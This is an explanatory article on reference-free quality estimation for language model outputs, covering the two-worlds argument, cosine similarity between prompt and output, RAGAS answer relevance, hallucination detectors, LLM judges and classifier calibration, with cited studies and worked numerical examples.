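# Reference-Free Quality Estimation for Language Model Outputs: Which Tasks It Can and Cannot Cover

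## Scoring an output without a correct answer to compare it with

Reference-free quality estimation means scoring a language model's output without a correct answer to compare it with. The usual method compares the output with a *reference*, which is an answer, a text or a set of labels that people accept as correct, mostly because people wrote or checked it. For example, a reference-based program might score a machine translation by counting the words it shares with a professional translator's version, while a reference-free program would use only the original sentence and the machine translation.

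A reference-based score is a function M(x, y, r) of the input x, the output y and the reference r. A reference-free score is a function M(x, y), or in some cases just M(y). How much information is lost without r depends on the task.

| Task | Example of an input | Acceptable outputs | What settles whether an output is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a sentence | "Der Zug hat Verspätung" | Several ("The train is late", "The train is delayed") | The German sentence, which is in the input |
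| Summarising an article | A news article | Very many | Mostly the article, which is in the input |
| Answering a factual question | "When did the Suez Canal open?" | One (1869) | A fact about the world, which is not in the input |
| Marking names in a sentence | "Jordan signed with Paris in June" | One set of labels | The sentence, the labelling rules and sometimes facts outside both |

Named entity recognition (NER) means finding each name and giving it a type, such as person, organisation or place. In the example, Jordan may be a footballer and Paris a club, or Jordan may be a country and Paris shorthand for the French government.

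### Why there is often no reference

Most language model outputs go straight to the person who asked for them, with no correct answer prepared beforehand. Someone who already had a good English version of a German sentence would not have sent it to a translation system. *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about translation. *From Text to Voice* (2026), a study of models that call outside software tools, notes that companies often lack complete correct labels for their own customers' data.

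References also cost money, because people have to write and verify them. In *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, a survey covering tasks from translation to image captioning, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) point out that one reference per input is often too few, because the same information can take many equally good forms. A summary that shares few words with the only reference summary may be bad, or it may just be different. When references are few, a reference-free score can even be better than a reference-based one, a result they credit to Kasai and colleagues. Reference-free scores can be expensive too, since many need large numbers of human ratings for training.

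The term *quality estimation* comes from machine translation, where the task used to be called confidence estimation. *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004) sorted translations into correct and incorrect. *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems* (Specia, Cancedda and colleagues, 2009) instead predicted a continuous score "without any information about the expected output". It used up to 84 features, such as sentence length and the number of alternative translations per word, and its predictions of human ratings from 1 to 5 were typically off by about 1.1 points. The first public competition under the present name was WMT's *Shared Task* (2012). Three professional translators rated each machine translation from 1 (translate it again from scratch) to 5 (little or no editing needed), and competing programs predicted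 the average rating from only the source sentence and the translation.

### What a reference-free score can draw on

Even a reference-based score measures quality only indirectly, through similarity to the reference, which Ito and colleagues call a *proxy*. Much of their survey is about what can replace this similarity. The substitutes fall into four kinds, according to the inputs they use.

Some methods use only the output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so garbled sentences score poorly. Readability formulas count words per sentence and syllables per word, and other measures count repeated phrases. All of these measures score "The train is early" and "The train is late" about the same, though only one translates the German.

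Comparing the output with the prompt tests whether the output is relevant. A typical method turns both texts into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures the angle between them. If the prompt asks when the Suez Canal opened, this method will flag an answer about railways, but it will hardly distinguish the correct year, "1869", from "1896", because both are about equally close to the question.

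A *source* is material that the output must respect, such as the German sentence, the article, or passages that a search system has retrieved. A program can test whether the article implies each sentence of the summary. It can also generate questions, answer them once from the article and once from the summary, and compare the answers. "The train is early" now fails these checks. They still miss padding, poor flow and rudeness, as Ito and colleagues note. The crudest version only compares key terms, so it misses an added "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence. A factual question comes without a source, so someone has to find one.

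The last resource is the knowledge stored in another model. That model may be a translation system that computes how probable the output is given the input, a program trained on past human ratings, or an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) treats all reference-free scoring as using one generation model to evaluate another. When only the question is available, a second model is the only one of these resources that can identify "1896" as wrong, and it can do so only if it has the correct date.

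Researchers still use references where they can. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) reviewed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and found that most of the metrics used were reference-based. The word-overlap measures BLEU and ROUGE were by far the most common.

### The two-worlds argument

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, consider the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" Suppose a model replies fluently that the decay speeds up with age. In world A, the study exists and reached that conclusion, while in world B it does not exist. The input x and output y are the same in both worlds, so any fixed function M(x, y) returns the same score, say 0.8, even though the answer is right in A and invented in B.

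No choice of cut-off helps. A cut-off of 0.7 accepts this answer in both worlds, which is wrong in B, and a cut-off of 0.9 rejects it in both, which is wrong in A. If the two worlds are equally likely, either policy is right half the time, no better than chance. Averaging ten such scores doesn't help either, because any combination of functions of x and y is still a function of x and y.

Mason and Anand prove a closely related result for the answering model. Suppose its probabilities depend only on the question. To be honest in world A, it must give the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated rate of failure. To be honest in world B, it must decline to answer with probability at least 1 − ε. The two probabilities would add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which exceeds 1 whenever ε is below one half, so no such model can be honest in both worlds. Even if the model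 can look things up, a supervisor who lacks the resources to check the claim will reward it equally in both worlds, and training on those rewards cannot teach the model the difference.

The argument needs two worlds with the same input but different correct answers, and some tasks have no such pair. For example, 17 × 24 is 408 in every world. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) sorts tasks by the same distinction, though it considers how well a model can perform rather than how well its outputs can be scored. Arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code are "fully verifiable" because the input fixes the answer. Factual questions are "ideally verifiable" because further context would fix the answer, but the input lacks it. Creative writing is "unverifiable" because correctness depends on taste, which no context can settle. Translation is close to fully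 verifiable, except for ambiguous sentences such as "Jordan signed with Paris in June", which is ideally verifiable when it stands alone.

Where the two worlds exist, a score can track correctness only with an added assumption or knowledge from outside the pair (x, y). "Fluent answers are usually right" is a poor assumption. Mason and Anand use a better one, that a model's word-by-word uncertainty tends to be higher when it makes errors. On their questions, this signal reached an AUC of 0.757, meaning it had a 75.7% chance of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that estimates of a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data depend on assumptions in the same way.

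An LLM judge also receives only x and y, but it is not a counterexample, because its weights carry outside knowledge from text that people wrote in the actual world. If journals in world A discuss the Yamamoto study and journals in world B do not, training produces two different judges, in effect two different functions M, and their scores can differ. This knowledge is limited to the training text, so it does not help the judge with a study that appeared last week.

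Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study what outside knowledge is enough to detect hallucinations. They treat each possible world as a set of true statements and ask whether a detector can eventually determine if a model produces anything outside the true set. Given only examples of true statements, it usually cannot. If the model can produce an endless list of statements, any finite number of confirmed ones is consistent both with a world in which the whole list is true and with a world in which only the confirmed ones are. A single statement from the list labelled "false" rules out the first world. They prove that labelled false examples always make detection possible in the long run, but the proof doesn't limit how long that takes.

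Adding more judges does not remove the need for such labels. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) studies schemes that pay people for reports nobody can check. In a large class of these schemes, people who tell the truth earn no more on average than they would under certain arrangements where everyone swaps the labels in the same way but otherwise reports faithfully. Similarly, five judges who all call good answers bad and bad answers good agree with one another as often as five sound judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do rank models from judges' comparisons alone, by estimating each judge's reliability along with each model's quality. But their method depends on a statistical model of how judges behave, and they warn that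 if the judgements are combined wrongly, more data can make the result more confidently wrong.

### How researchers test the scores

Somebody therefore has to check the assumption behind a reference-free score against human judgements or known correct answers, at least for a sample. This check, called *meta-evaluation*, is less common than one might expect. Of the 102 papers in the Schmidtová survey that evaluated a text-generating system, 98 used automatic metrics and 53 used both metrics and human raters, but only a minority related the two sets of results to each other.

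The most common test of a score is its correlation with human ratings. N systems and M inputs give N × M outputs, each with a score and a human rating. Pearson's r measures how close these pairs of numbers lie to a straight line, and Spearman's ρ does the same for their ranks. Kendall's τ compares how many pairs of outputs have the same order by score and by human rating with how many have opposite orders. *System-level* correlation averages each system's scores and ratings over all inputs, then correlates the N pairs of averages. *Item-level* correlation compares single outputs, either pooled together or grouped by input or by system. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) use "item level" only for grouping by system.

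The same score can perform very differently at the two levels. One dataset in that study has 16 translation systems and 376 sentences. Averaging over the sentences reduces independent errors by a factor of about 19 (the square root of 376), so a score too erratic to trust on any one translation may still rank the 16 systems correctly. That is enough for choosing a system, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether a particular translation is right. Gao and colleagues compared twelve combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient on 32 metrics, and on a standard summarisation dataset no two combinations ranked the metrics identically. A reported "correlation with human judgement" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

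Yes-or-no verdicts need other measures. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that looked for rule violations in 1,000 outputs, 83 of which broke a rule. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has the higher plain accuracy, 0.90 to A's 0.85, but a judge that passed everything would score 0.92. Balanced accuracy averages the share of violations caught and the share of acceptable outputs passed. On this measure, A scores 0.81, B 0.75 and the judge that passes everything 0.50.

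Collot and colleagues want to compare how often different models misbehave. The difference between two models' violation rates, as reported by a judge, equals the true difference times (2 × balanced accuracy − 1). A true gap of 10 points becomes about 6 with judge A and about 5 with judge B, so A is better for this purpose. A team that has to review every flagged output by hand might reasonably choose B.

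Cohen's kappa, the best-known form of chance-corrected agreement, adjusts the observed agreement p for q, the agreement two raters would reach by chance given how often each says yes: κ = (p − q) / (1 − q). On the counts above, kappa is 0.38 for A and 0.42 for B, so it ranks B higher, as plain accuracy does. Collot and colleagues object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, which is irrelevant when the truth is known, and that it can fall sharply when one class is rare. The first objection is weaker for summaries or stories, where the human label is one rater's opinion.

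Adding ten points to every score would leave all of the correlations unchanged, so they can't reveal a constant shift. Such shifts do occur. In *From Text to Voice*, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the tool calls of three models with and without seeing the correct call, and all three models scored higher when the judges didn't see it. The paper suggests that judges who see the correct call mark down harmless deviations. Scores would also be higher without the correct call if judges overlooked real errors when they couldn't see it. Anyone who wants to report a pass rate, rather than a ranking, has to find out which explanation is right.

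## Cosine similarity between the prompt and the output

Cosine similarity is about the cheapest way to check an output against its prompt. It needs no reference and no LLM judge, only an *embedding model*, a neural network that turns a text into a vector with a fixed number of coordinates. Training pushes texts with similar meanings towards vectors that point in similar directions. If p is the vector of the prompt and a is the vector of the output, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

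cos(p, a) = (p · a) / (‖p‖ × ‖a‖)

The dot product p · a multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The length ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of p's squared coordinates. Dividing the dot product by both lengths makes the score depend only on the vectors' directions, so doubling every coordinate of a does not change it. The score can range from −1 to 1, but *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) notes that it usually lies between 0 and 1 for text embeddings.

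### A worked example

Three invented coordinates are enough to show the arithmetic, though real vectors are much longer (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072 coordinates). Suppose the prompt "When did the Suez Canal open?" has the vector (4, 3, 0), whose length is √(16 + 9) = 5. One output is correct: "In November 1869, after ten years of digging." Another is wrong but repeats more of the question: "The Suez Canal opened in 1896." A third just copies the prompt.

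| Output | Vector | Dot product with the prompt | Length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | (2, 1, 2) | 8 + 3 + 0 = 11 | 3 | 11 / (5 × 3) = 0.73 |
| Wrong answer | (2, 2, 1) | 8 + 6 + 0 = 14 | 3 | 14 / (5 × 3) = 0.93 |
| Copy of the prompt | (4, 3, 0) | 16 + 9 + 0 = 25 | 5 | 25 / (5 × 5) = 1.00 |

This ranking is backwards because the prompt's third coordinate is zero. Anything an output adds there makes its vector longer without increasing the dot product, so the cosine falls. But an answer has to add something that the question doesn't contain. These numbers are invented, so they show only that the formula allows such a ranking. It would take experiments to find out how often it happens with real embeddings.

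### What the score picks up and what it misses

Cosine similarity mostly measures whether the prompt and output share a topic, so it is a reasonable filter for outputs that ignore the prompt altogether. This emphasis on topic comes from how researchers define similarity. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) points out that the standard human rating scale, from 0 for different topics to 1 for full equivalence, is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

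Cao also measured how embedding models handle negated sentences. For one test sentence, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", human raters gave the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" a similarity of 0.96. Eight of nine embedding models scored the sentence's negation as more similar to it than this paraphrase was, and the ninth scored the two equally. One of the eight, bge-base-en-v1.5, scored the negation 0.96 and the paraphrase 0.88.

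The polar bear example is a bad case. Across all pairs that people rated above 0.8, the models ranked the paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they did so only about half the time. Cao got better results by giving more weight to the coordinates that best separate negations from paraphrases, which suggests that the vectors contain the information but plain cosine similarity gives it too little weight. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains the embedding model, using example sentences from a large language model.

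*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests almost directly whether prompt–output cosine can detect wrong numbers. It uses 1,000 finance questions, each with a right and a wrong answer that differ only in one number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer is "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and the wrong one has 5% instead. Averaged over 13 embedding models, the right answer had the higher cosine with the question 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Embedding models built on large language models did a little better than smaller ones (56% against 51%), and accuracy on four-digit integers was at chance.

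These questions require a comparison (is 20 more than 15?), so they test some reasoning as well as sensitivity to numbers. A question that asks for a year provides even less information for cosine similarity, because it contains no number to compare with the answer.

### Tasks where closeness is the aim

A paraphrase, grammar correction or translation should keep the meaning of its input and add nothing, so a low cosine similarity between input and output is a warning sign. For translation, the embedding model has to place both languages in the same space. A high cosine is weaker evidence that the output is good, because dropping a "not" barely changes the score, and a paraphrasing program that returns its input unchanged gets the maximum score.

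Summaries are a mixed case, since they should stay on the article's subject but leave out most of its content. *Sentence Embeddings as an intermediate target in end-to-end summarisation* (2025) found cosine similarity useful for comparing systems of similar design but misleading across different designs. The metric overrated a baseline that averaged the vectors in a document, and it favoured a system whose summaries repeated themselves.

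High similarity can also be the goal when comparing two outputs. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) shortens prompts to reduce processing, then compares the model's response to the short prompt with its response to the original. A high cosine similarity means that shortening the prompt did not change the response much. Both responses may still be wrong, since the comparison measures only the effect of compression.

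### RAGAS: comparing questions with questions

Since a good answer has to add information, comparing it directly with the question puts it at a disadvantage. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, get round this by turning the answer back into questions. RAGAS is a set of scores for *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and passes them to a language model along with the user's question. Its "answer relevance" score takes three steps:

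1. A language model receives the answer, without the question, and the instruction "Generate a question for the given answer". It does this n times, producing questions q₁ to qₙ.
2. An embedding model converts the original question q and the generated questions into vectors.
3. The score is the average cosine: AR = (1/n) × [cos(q, q₁) + … + cos(q, qₙ)].

Given the answer "The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and is 193 kilometres long," the model might generate "When did the Suez Canal open?", "When did the Suez Canal open and how long is it?" and "How long is the Suez Canal?" If their cosines with the original question are 1.00, 0.85 and 0.70, the answer scores the mean, 0.85. The unrequested length lowers the score, as Es and colleagues intend for redundant and incomplete answers.

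Without the length, the answer would score close to 1. So would the incorrect answer "The Suez Canal opened in 1896", because a model would generate the same question from either sentence. Es and colleagues say that the score "does not take into account factuality". A bare "1869" would probably score low despite being correct, since a model given only the number can't infer that the question was about a canal.

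To test answer relevance, Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events and had ChatGPT write a question about each, a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one. Two people chose the more relevant answer in each pair and agreed about 90% of the time. Answer relevance matched the human choice in 78% of pairs. ChatGPT's own scores from 0 to 10 matched it in 52%, and its direct choices of the better answer matched it in 40%, worse than guessing. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error on the 78% is about 11 points either way. More importantly, the weaker answers were incomplete rather than false, so the experiment doesn't test whether answer relevance tracks correctness.

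Later work has found more accurate ways to measure relevance. *ARES* (2023) trains a separate judge model for each quality and reports beating RAGAS on answer relevance by an average of 14.4 percentage points. The cosine average is also awkward to interpret. *ragR* (2026), a version of RAGAS for the R programming language, has to map it onto a three-point scale before comparing it with human ratings.

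### How training can make the angles arbitrary

All of these scores assume that the angle between two vectors reflects how similar the things they represent are. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that this assumption fails for some models. The paper studies matrix factorisation, a method common in recommender systems, which learns a vector for every user and every item, such as a film, so that their dot product predicts which films a user will choose. Multiplying the second coordinate of every user vector by ten and dividing the second coordinate of every film vector by ten changes the angles between the film vectors, even though every dot product, and so every prediction, stays the same.

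Suppose a recommendation model gives two films the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Dividing the second coordinates by ten gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. Multiplying them by ten gives (1, 10) and (1, −10), with a cosine of −0.98. If the user vectors change to compensate, all three models make the same predictions, even though the films appear unrelated in the first, nearly identical in the second and nearly opposite in the third.

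Whether training leaves this freedom depends on its *regularisation*, a penalty that discourages large numbers. Steck and colleagues analyse two common penalties. The first applies to the product of the two learned matrices and permits any such rescaling, including one that gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. The second applies to the user and item vectors separately and leaves only one solution, apart from rotations, which don't affect angles. Whether those angles are the best match for meaning remains an open question. Deep networks combine several kinds of regularisation, so Steck and colleagues expect them to have similar or larger problems, but their proofs cover only linear models.

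Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but considers the general warning too broad. Training that forces every vector to have length 1 removes the freedom to stretch individual coordinates, because stretching one would break that constraint. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the angles are already distorted. Many text embedding models, including the widely used sentence-transformers, normalise during training. Steck and colleagues also list training with cosine similarity as a remedy, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the more general point that a linear change of coordinates can preserve all the information in a set of vectors and still alter their cosines.

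Modern embedding models are therefore unlikely to produce arbitrary angles of this kind. A more ordinary problem is that scores from different models fall in different ranges. In Cao's data, sentence pairs that people rated between 0 and 0.2 had cosines between 0.2 and 0.8 with most models, and between 0.6 and 1 with the E5 family. A cut-off of 0.75 that works with one model may accept nearly everything with another.

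Replacing the cosine with another formula gains little. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity formulas on 19 embedding models. In ten models, the differences between texts were spread over many coordinates, and the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with human labels by an average of 0.001. In the other nine, a few coordinates dominated, and the best alternative improved the correlation by 0.055. Most models designed for search and similarity belong to the first group.

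### Comparing answers with retrieved documents

A prompt seldom contains the facts needed to check an answer, so it is fairer to test cosine similarity on documents that do. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) did this for RAG systems by comparing each response with the retrieved documents. Its score averages 1 minus the highest cosine between the response and any one document, a word-level similarity score, and a score from an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. A higher total means that the response is more likely to be a hallucination, defined here as a response the documents do not support.

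Sinha then fixed the *coverage*, the share of hallucinations that the detector has to catch, at 95%. To do this, Sinha scored a set of known hallucinations (about 600 in the larger datasets) and set the cut-off so that 95% of them lay above it. If new hallucinations resemble the known ones, the detector will catch about 95% of them too. That leaves the false-positive rate to measure, which is the share of faithful responses that the detector flags by mistake.

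| Dataset | Where the hallucinations came from | Coverage achieved | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Synthetic: answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The baseline for the last column is a false-positive rate of 95%, because a detector that flagged 95% of responses at random would also achieve 95% coverage. The result on HaluEval is therefore no better than chance. The result on RAGTruth is barely better, and it is based on 65 faithful responses, with a confidence interval of 77% to 95%. The result on WikiBio is better than chance, but 92% of its 238 texts contained hallucinations, so the 50% is based on only about 19 faithful texts.

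The cosine part performed no better alone. It flagged every faithful response on HaluEval, and using OpenAI's larger embedding model gave the same result. Lowering the coverage target to 80% still left a false-positive rate of 90%, so the strict target did not explain the failure.

The synthetic hallucinations were easy to detect because a swapped answer is about something else. Their average score was 0.49, compared with 0.11 for faithful responses. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 and 0.30, respectively. When Sinha read 30 HaluEval examples, 87% of the hallucinations were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences that stayed on the subject of the document. Validating a detector on swapped answers therefore gives a far too favourable result.

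The texts contained the evidence needed to catch many of these errors. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, caught 67% of the hallucinations in HaluEval and wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful responses. The embedding method was set to catch 95% of hallucinations, so the two false-positive rates are not directly comparable, but Sinha estimates that it would still have flagged about 78% of faithful responses if set to catch 67%.

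Sinha also argues that cosine similarity will get worse at this job as language models improve, because better models make errors that are more plausible. The evidence for this is weak, since it mainly comes from comparing GPT-3's biographies with ChatGPT's answers, which are different tasks. The false-positive rate on RAGTruth also hardly varied between model families (86% to 89%).

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar et al., 2026) reports a similarly poor result for cosine similarity on answers to 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Cosine similarity detected hallucinations with an AUC of 0.41, worse than guessing (0.50). A classifier that used the answering model's internal activations reached 0.86, although the labels came from another language model, not people.

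### An audit of 2,000 outputs

In *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of score on the same 2,000 question answering and summarisation outputs. They all work for DGrid AI, an inference company. Their paper is about networks in which independent operators run language models and earn rewards based on the quality of the outputs, so the wrong operators are rewarded if the scores are inaccurate.

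Over both tasks together, similarity in meaning to a reference or other target text had a Pearson correlation of 0.733 with the quality signal that Tian and colleagues wanted to predict. "Query-output alignment", which was supposed to measure how well an output fits its prompt, had a correlation of −0.437. Outputs that appeared to fit the prompt better tended to be worse. Splitting the results by task shows where this came from (QA stands for question answering, r for Pearson's and ρ for Spearman's correlation):

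| Score | r, QA | r, summaries | ρ, QA | ρ, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference or target | 0.863 | 0.433 | 0.796 | 0.357 |
| Fit between prompt and output ("alignment") | −0.571 | 0.102 | −0.493 | 0.058 |
| Agreement between evaluators | −0.553 | 0.188 | −0.401 | 0.239 |
| Weighted average of all scores | 0.742 | 0.443 | 0.720 | 0.408 |
| Same, without alignment and agreement | 0.893 | 0.438 | 0.795 | 0.408 |

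The alignment score behind the −0.437 came from entailment-style models, so that figure does not measure prompt–output cosine similarity. Still, the two methods may share a weakness. "When did the Suez Canal open?" implies that the canal opened, but not that it opened in 1869. An entailment model that checks whether the prompt supports the output could therefore score a vague restatement above an informative answer, much as cosine similarity favors a copy of the prompt. Tian and colleagues do not test this explanation. They say only that such models are sensitive to the task and may not transfer.

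The figure of 0.733 also needs care because Tian and colleagues describe their quality signal loosely, saying it can include human annotations, verdicts from strong judge models or both. If the signal depended on the reference, a score based on similarity to the reference would have an unfair advantage. The negative correlations are more useful to anyone building a combined score. Dropping alignment and agreement, two plausible components, raised the overall correlation of the weighted average from 0.513 to 0.760.

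Cosine is not a reliable test of truth even with a reference. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 language models what they knew about 4,685 people, tools and other subjects. An LLM judge with a fact sheet on each subject decided whether a response contained at least one specific, correct fact that the question had not given away. The cosine between response and fact sheet averaged 0.88 for responses that passed and 0.80 for those that attempted an answer and failed, but the two groups overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them. The failures included vague answers as well as invented ones, but the worst disagreements between cosine and the judge were over confident, entirely fabricated biographies of little-known researchers with common names, because an invented career in the right subfield uses much the same vocabulary as the real one.

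## Classifier confidence as a sign of quality

A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and gives each class a probability. Its *confidence* is the probability of the class it picks. A language model is also a kind of classifier, since at each step it gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). People use these probabilities to estimate three things, and showing that one use works is only weak evidence that the other two do.

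| Where the probability comes from | What people take it to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A separate classifier that reads the generated text | Whether the text has a requested property | An emotion classifier checks that a story is sad |
| The classifier that chose the label | How often its labels are right | A review classifier's mean confidence stands in for its accuracy |
| The language model that wrote the text | How good the text is | A translation program flags sentences to which it gave a low probability |

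### Checking for a requested emotion or style

When a prompt asks for a sad text, the correct label is already known, so an emotion classifier can check whether the output is sad without a human-written text for comparison. The two-worlds argument mostly doesn't apply here, because a story can sound sad or cheerful whether or not its events happened. The same is true of sentiment, politeness and formality. People still supply the standard when they label the classifier's training texts, but they do this once instead of for every output.

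Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025), in *LLM-based Affective Text Generation Quality Based on Different Quantization Values*, used this method to find out how much language models lose when engineers store their weights with fewer bits. Five models wrote texts for seven emotions, and a classifier trained on people's descriptions of emotional situations labelled the results. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of texts labelled "sad" that were meant to be sad) with recall (the share of texts meant to be sad that got the label). GPT-4o separately rated the writing from 1 to 5. Three of the models, all with 8-bit weights, show how far the two kinds of score can diverge:

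| Model | F1 from the emotion classifier | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.64 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.73 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Llama-2-7B matches Mistral-7B on classifier score and beats a model ten times its size, but GPT-4o rated Llama-2-7B's texts the least coherent of the three. The ratings come from an LLM judge, not from people, but such a gap is to be expected because a classifier trained to tell sad texts from angry ones relies on whatever features separate the two, and a garbled sad text still has those features. For example, the classifier would probably label "Tears, grief, so sad, such grief" as sad. Anyone who uses a classifier to check style therefore needs a separate score for writing quality.

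The classifier's own errors also limit what its score can show. Its F1 was 0.75 on texts by people and 0.74 on texts by the best generators, so the remaining errors may come from the generators or the classifier. It recognised only 43% of people's descriptions of shame, so it might misclassify more than half of a model's texts about shame even if all of them were convincing, unless the model named the emotion outright. The score is therefore more useful for comparing generators than for stating how often one of them succeeds.

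### Confidence and calibration

Sometimes the output is itself a label, for example when a company has a model sort customer complaints by topic. No request fixes the right label here, so people look to the model's confidence instead. A classifier computes a raw score z for each of its K classes, and the *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

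With two classes, raw scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The *maximum softmax probability* is the larger one, 0.88. *Average confidence* is the mean of this maximum over n items:

AC = (1/n) × [max p(x₁) + … + max p(xₙ)]

Average confidence equals accuracy if the classifier is *calibrated*, which means that it is right on 90% of the items with a confidence of 0.9, on 60% of those with 0.6, and so on. If a classifier sorts 100 complaints with an average confidence of 0.90 but gets only 75 right, its average confidence overstates its accuracy by 15 points.

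*Expected calibration error* (ECE) looks at the mismatch more closely. It groups items into bins with similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the items:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

If 50 of the complaints have a mean confidence of 0.98 and 44 are classified correctly (88%), the gap in the first bin is 0.10. If the other 50 have a mean confidence of 0.82 and 31 are classified correctly (62%), the gap in the second bin is 0.20. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. It matches the overall gap because both bins are overconfident. If one bin were 10 points overconfident and the other 10 points underconfident, average confidence would equal accuracy, but the ECE would be 0.10.

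A calibrated classifier may still not help find errors. If a classifier is right 75% of the time and gives every item a confidence of 0.75, its expected calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect predictions.

The usual fix for poor calibration, *temperature scaling*, divides the raw scores by a number T chosen on labelled data. With T = 2, the scores 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73 while the chosen label stays the same. This works for new data that resemble the labelled data. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work in which calibration tends to get worse on data that differ, even where accuracy partly holds up.

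### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues propose a method that needs no calibrated probabilities, because it only counts how many items lie above a cut-off. They call it average thresholded confidence (ATC), and it has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled data that it did not train on, and measure its accuracy. Suppose this is 80%.
2. Set the threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence on these data, so that 80% of the items exceed it.
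3. Run the classifier on the new, unlabelled items and count how many exceed the same threshold. If 65% do, the accuracy estimate is 65%.

The method does not require every item above the threshold to be right. Out of 1,000 labelled items, 800 lie above the threshold, and the classifier makes 200 errors. If 90 of those errors lie above the threshold, the other 110 are among the 200 items below it, which leaves 90 correct items below. These offset the 90 errors above, so the number of items above the threshold still equals the number of correct items, 800.

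On new data, the estimate is accurate only if the number of wrong items above the threshold still equals the number of right items below it. Suppose 650 of 1,000 new items lie above the threshold and 150 of these are wrong, while 50 of the 350 items below it are right. The true accuracy is then (500 + 50) / 1,000 = 55%, so the estimate of 65% is ten points too high.

Garg and colleagues compared estimated accuracy with true accuracy on many kinds of changed data. These are the average errors, in percentage points, for two text datasets and two image datasets. The figures in the ATC column were calculated with temperature scaling and with negative entropy instead of the maximum probability. Negative entropy depends on how probability is spread across all the classes.

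| New data | Average confidence | Same, after temperature scaling | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Online comments, split by the demographic group they mention | 16.8 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| New photos and sketches of familiar classes | 18.1 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| New kinds of object within familiar classes (the hardest case) | 41.7 | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method in all four rows. But a team with only unlabelled data can't tell whether its case is more like the first row or the last.

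### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the accuracy

No method can remove this uncertainty in general. Garg and colleagues prove that complete knowledge of the old labeled data and the new unlabeled inputs determines an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if it also determines how likely each label is for each new input.

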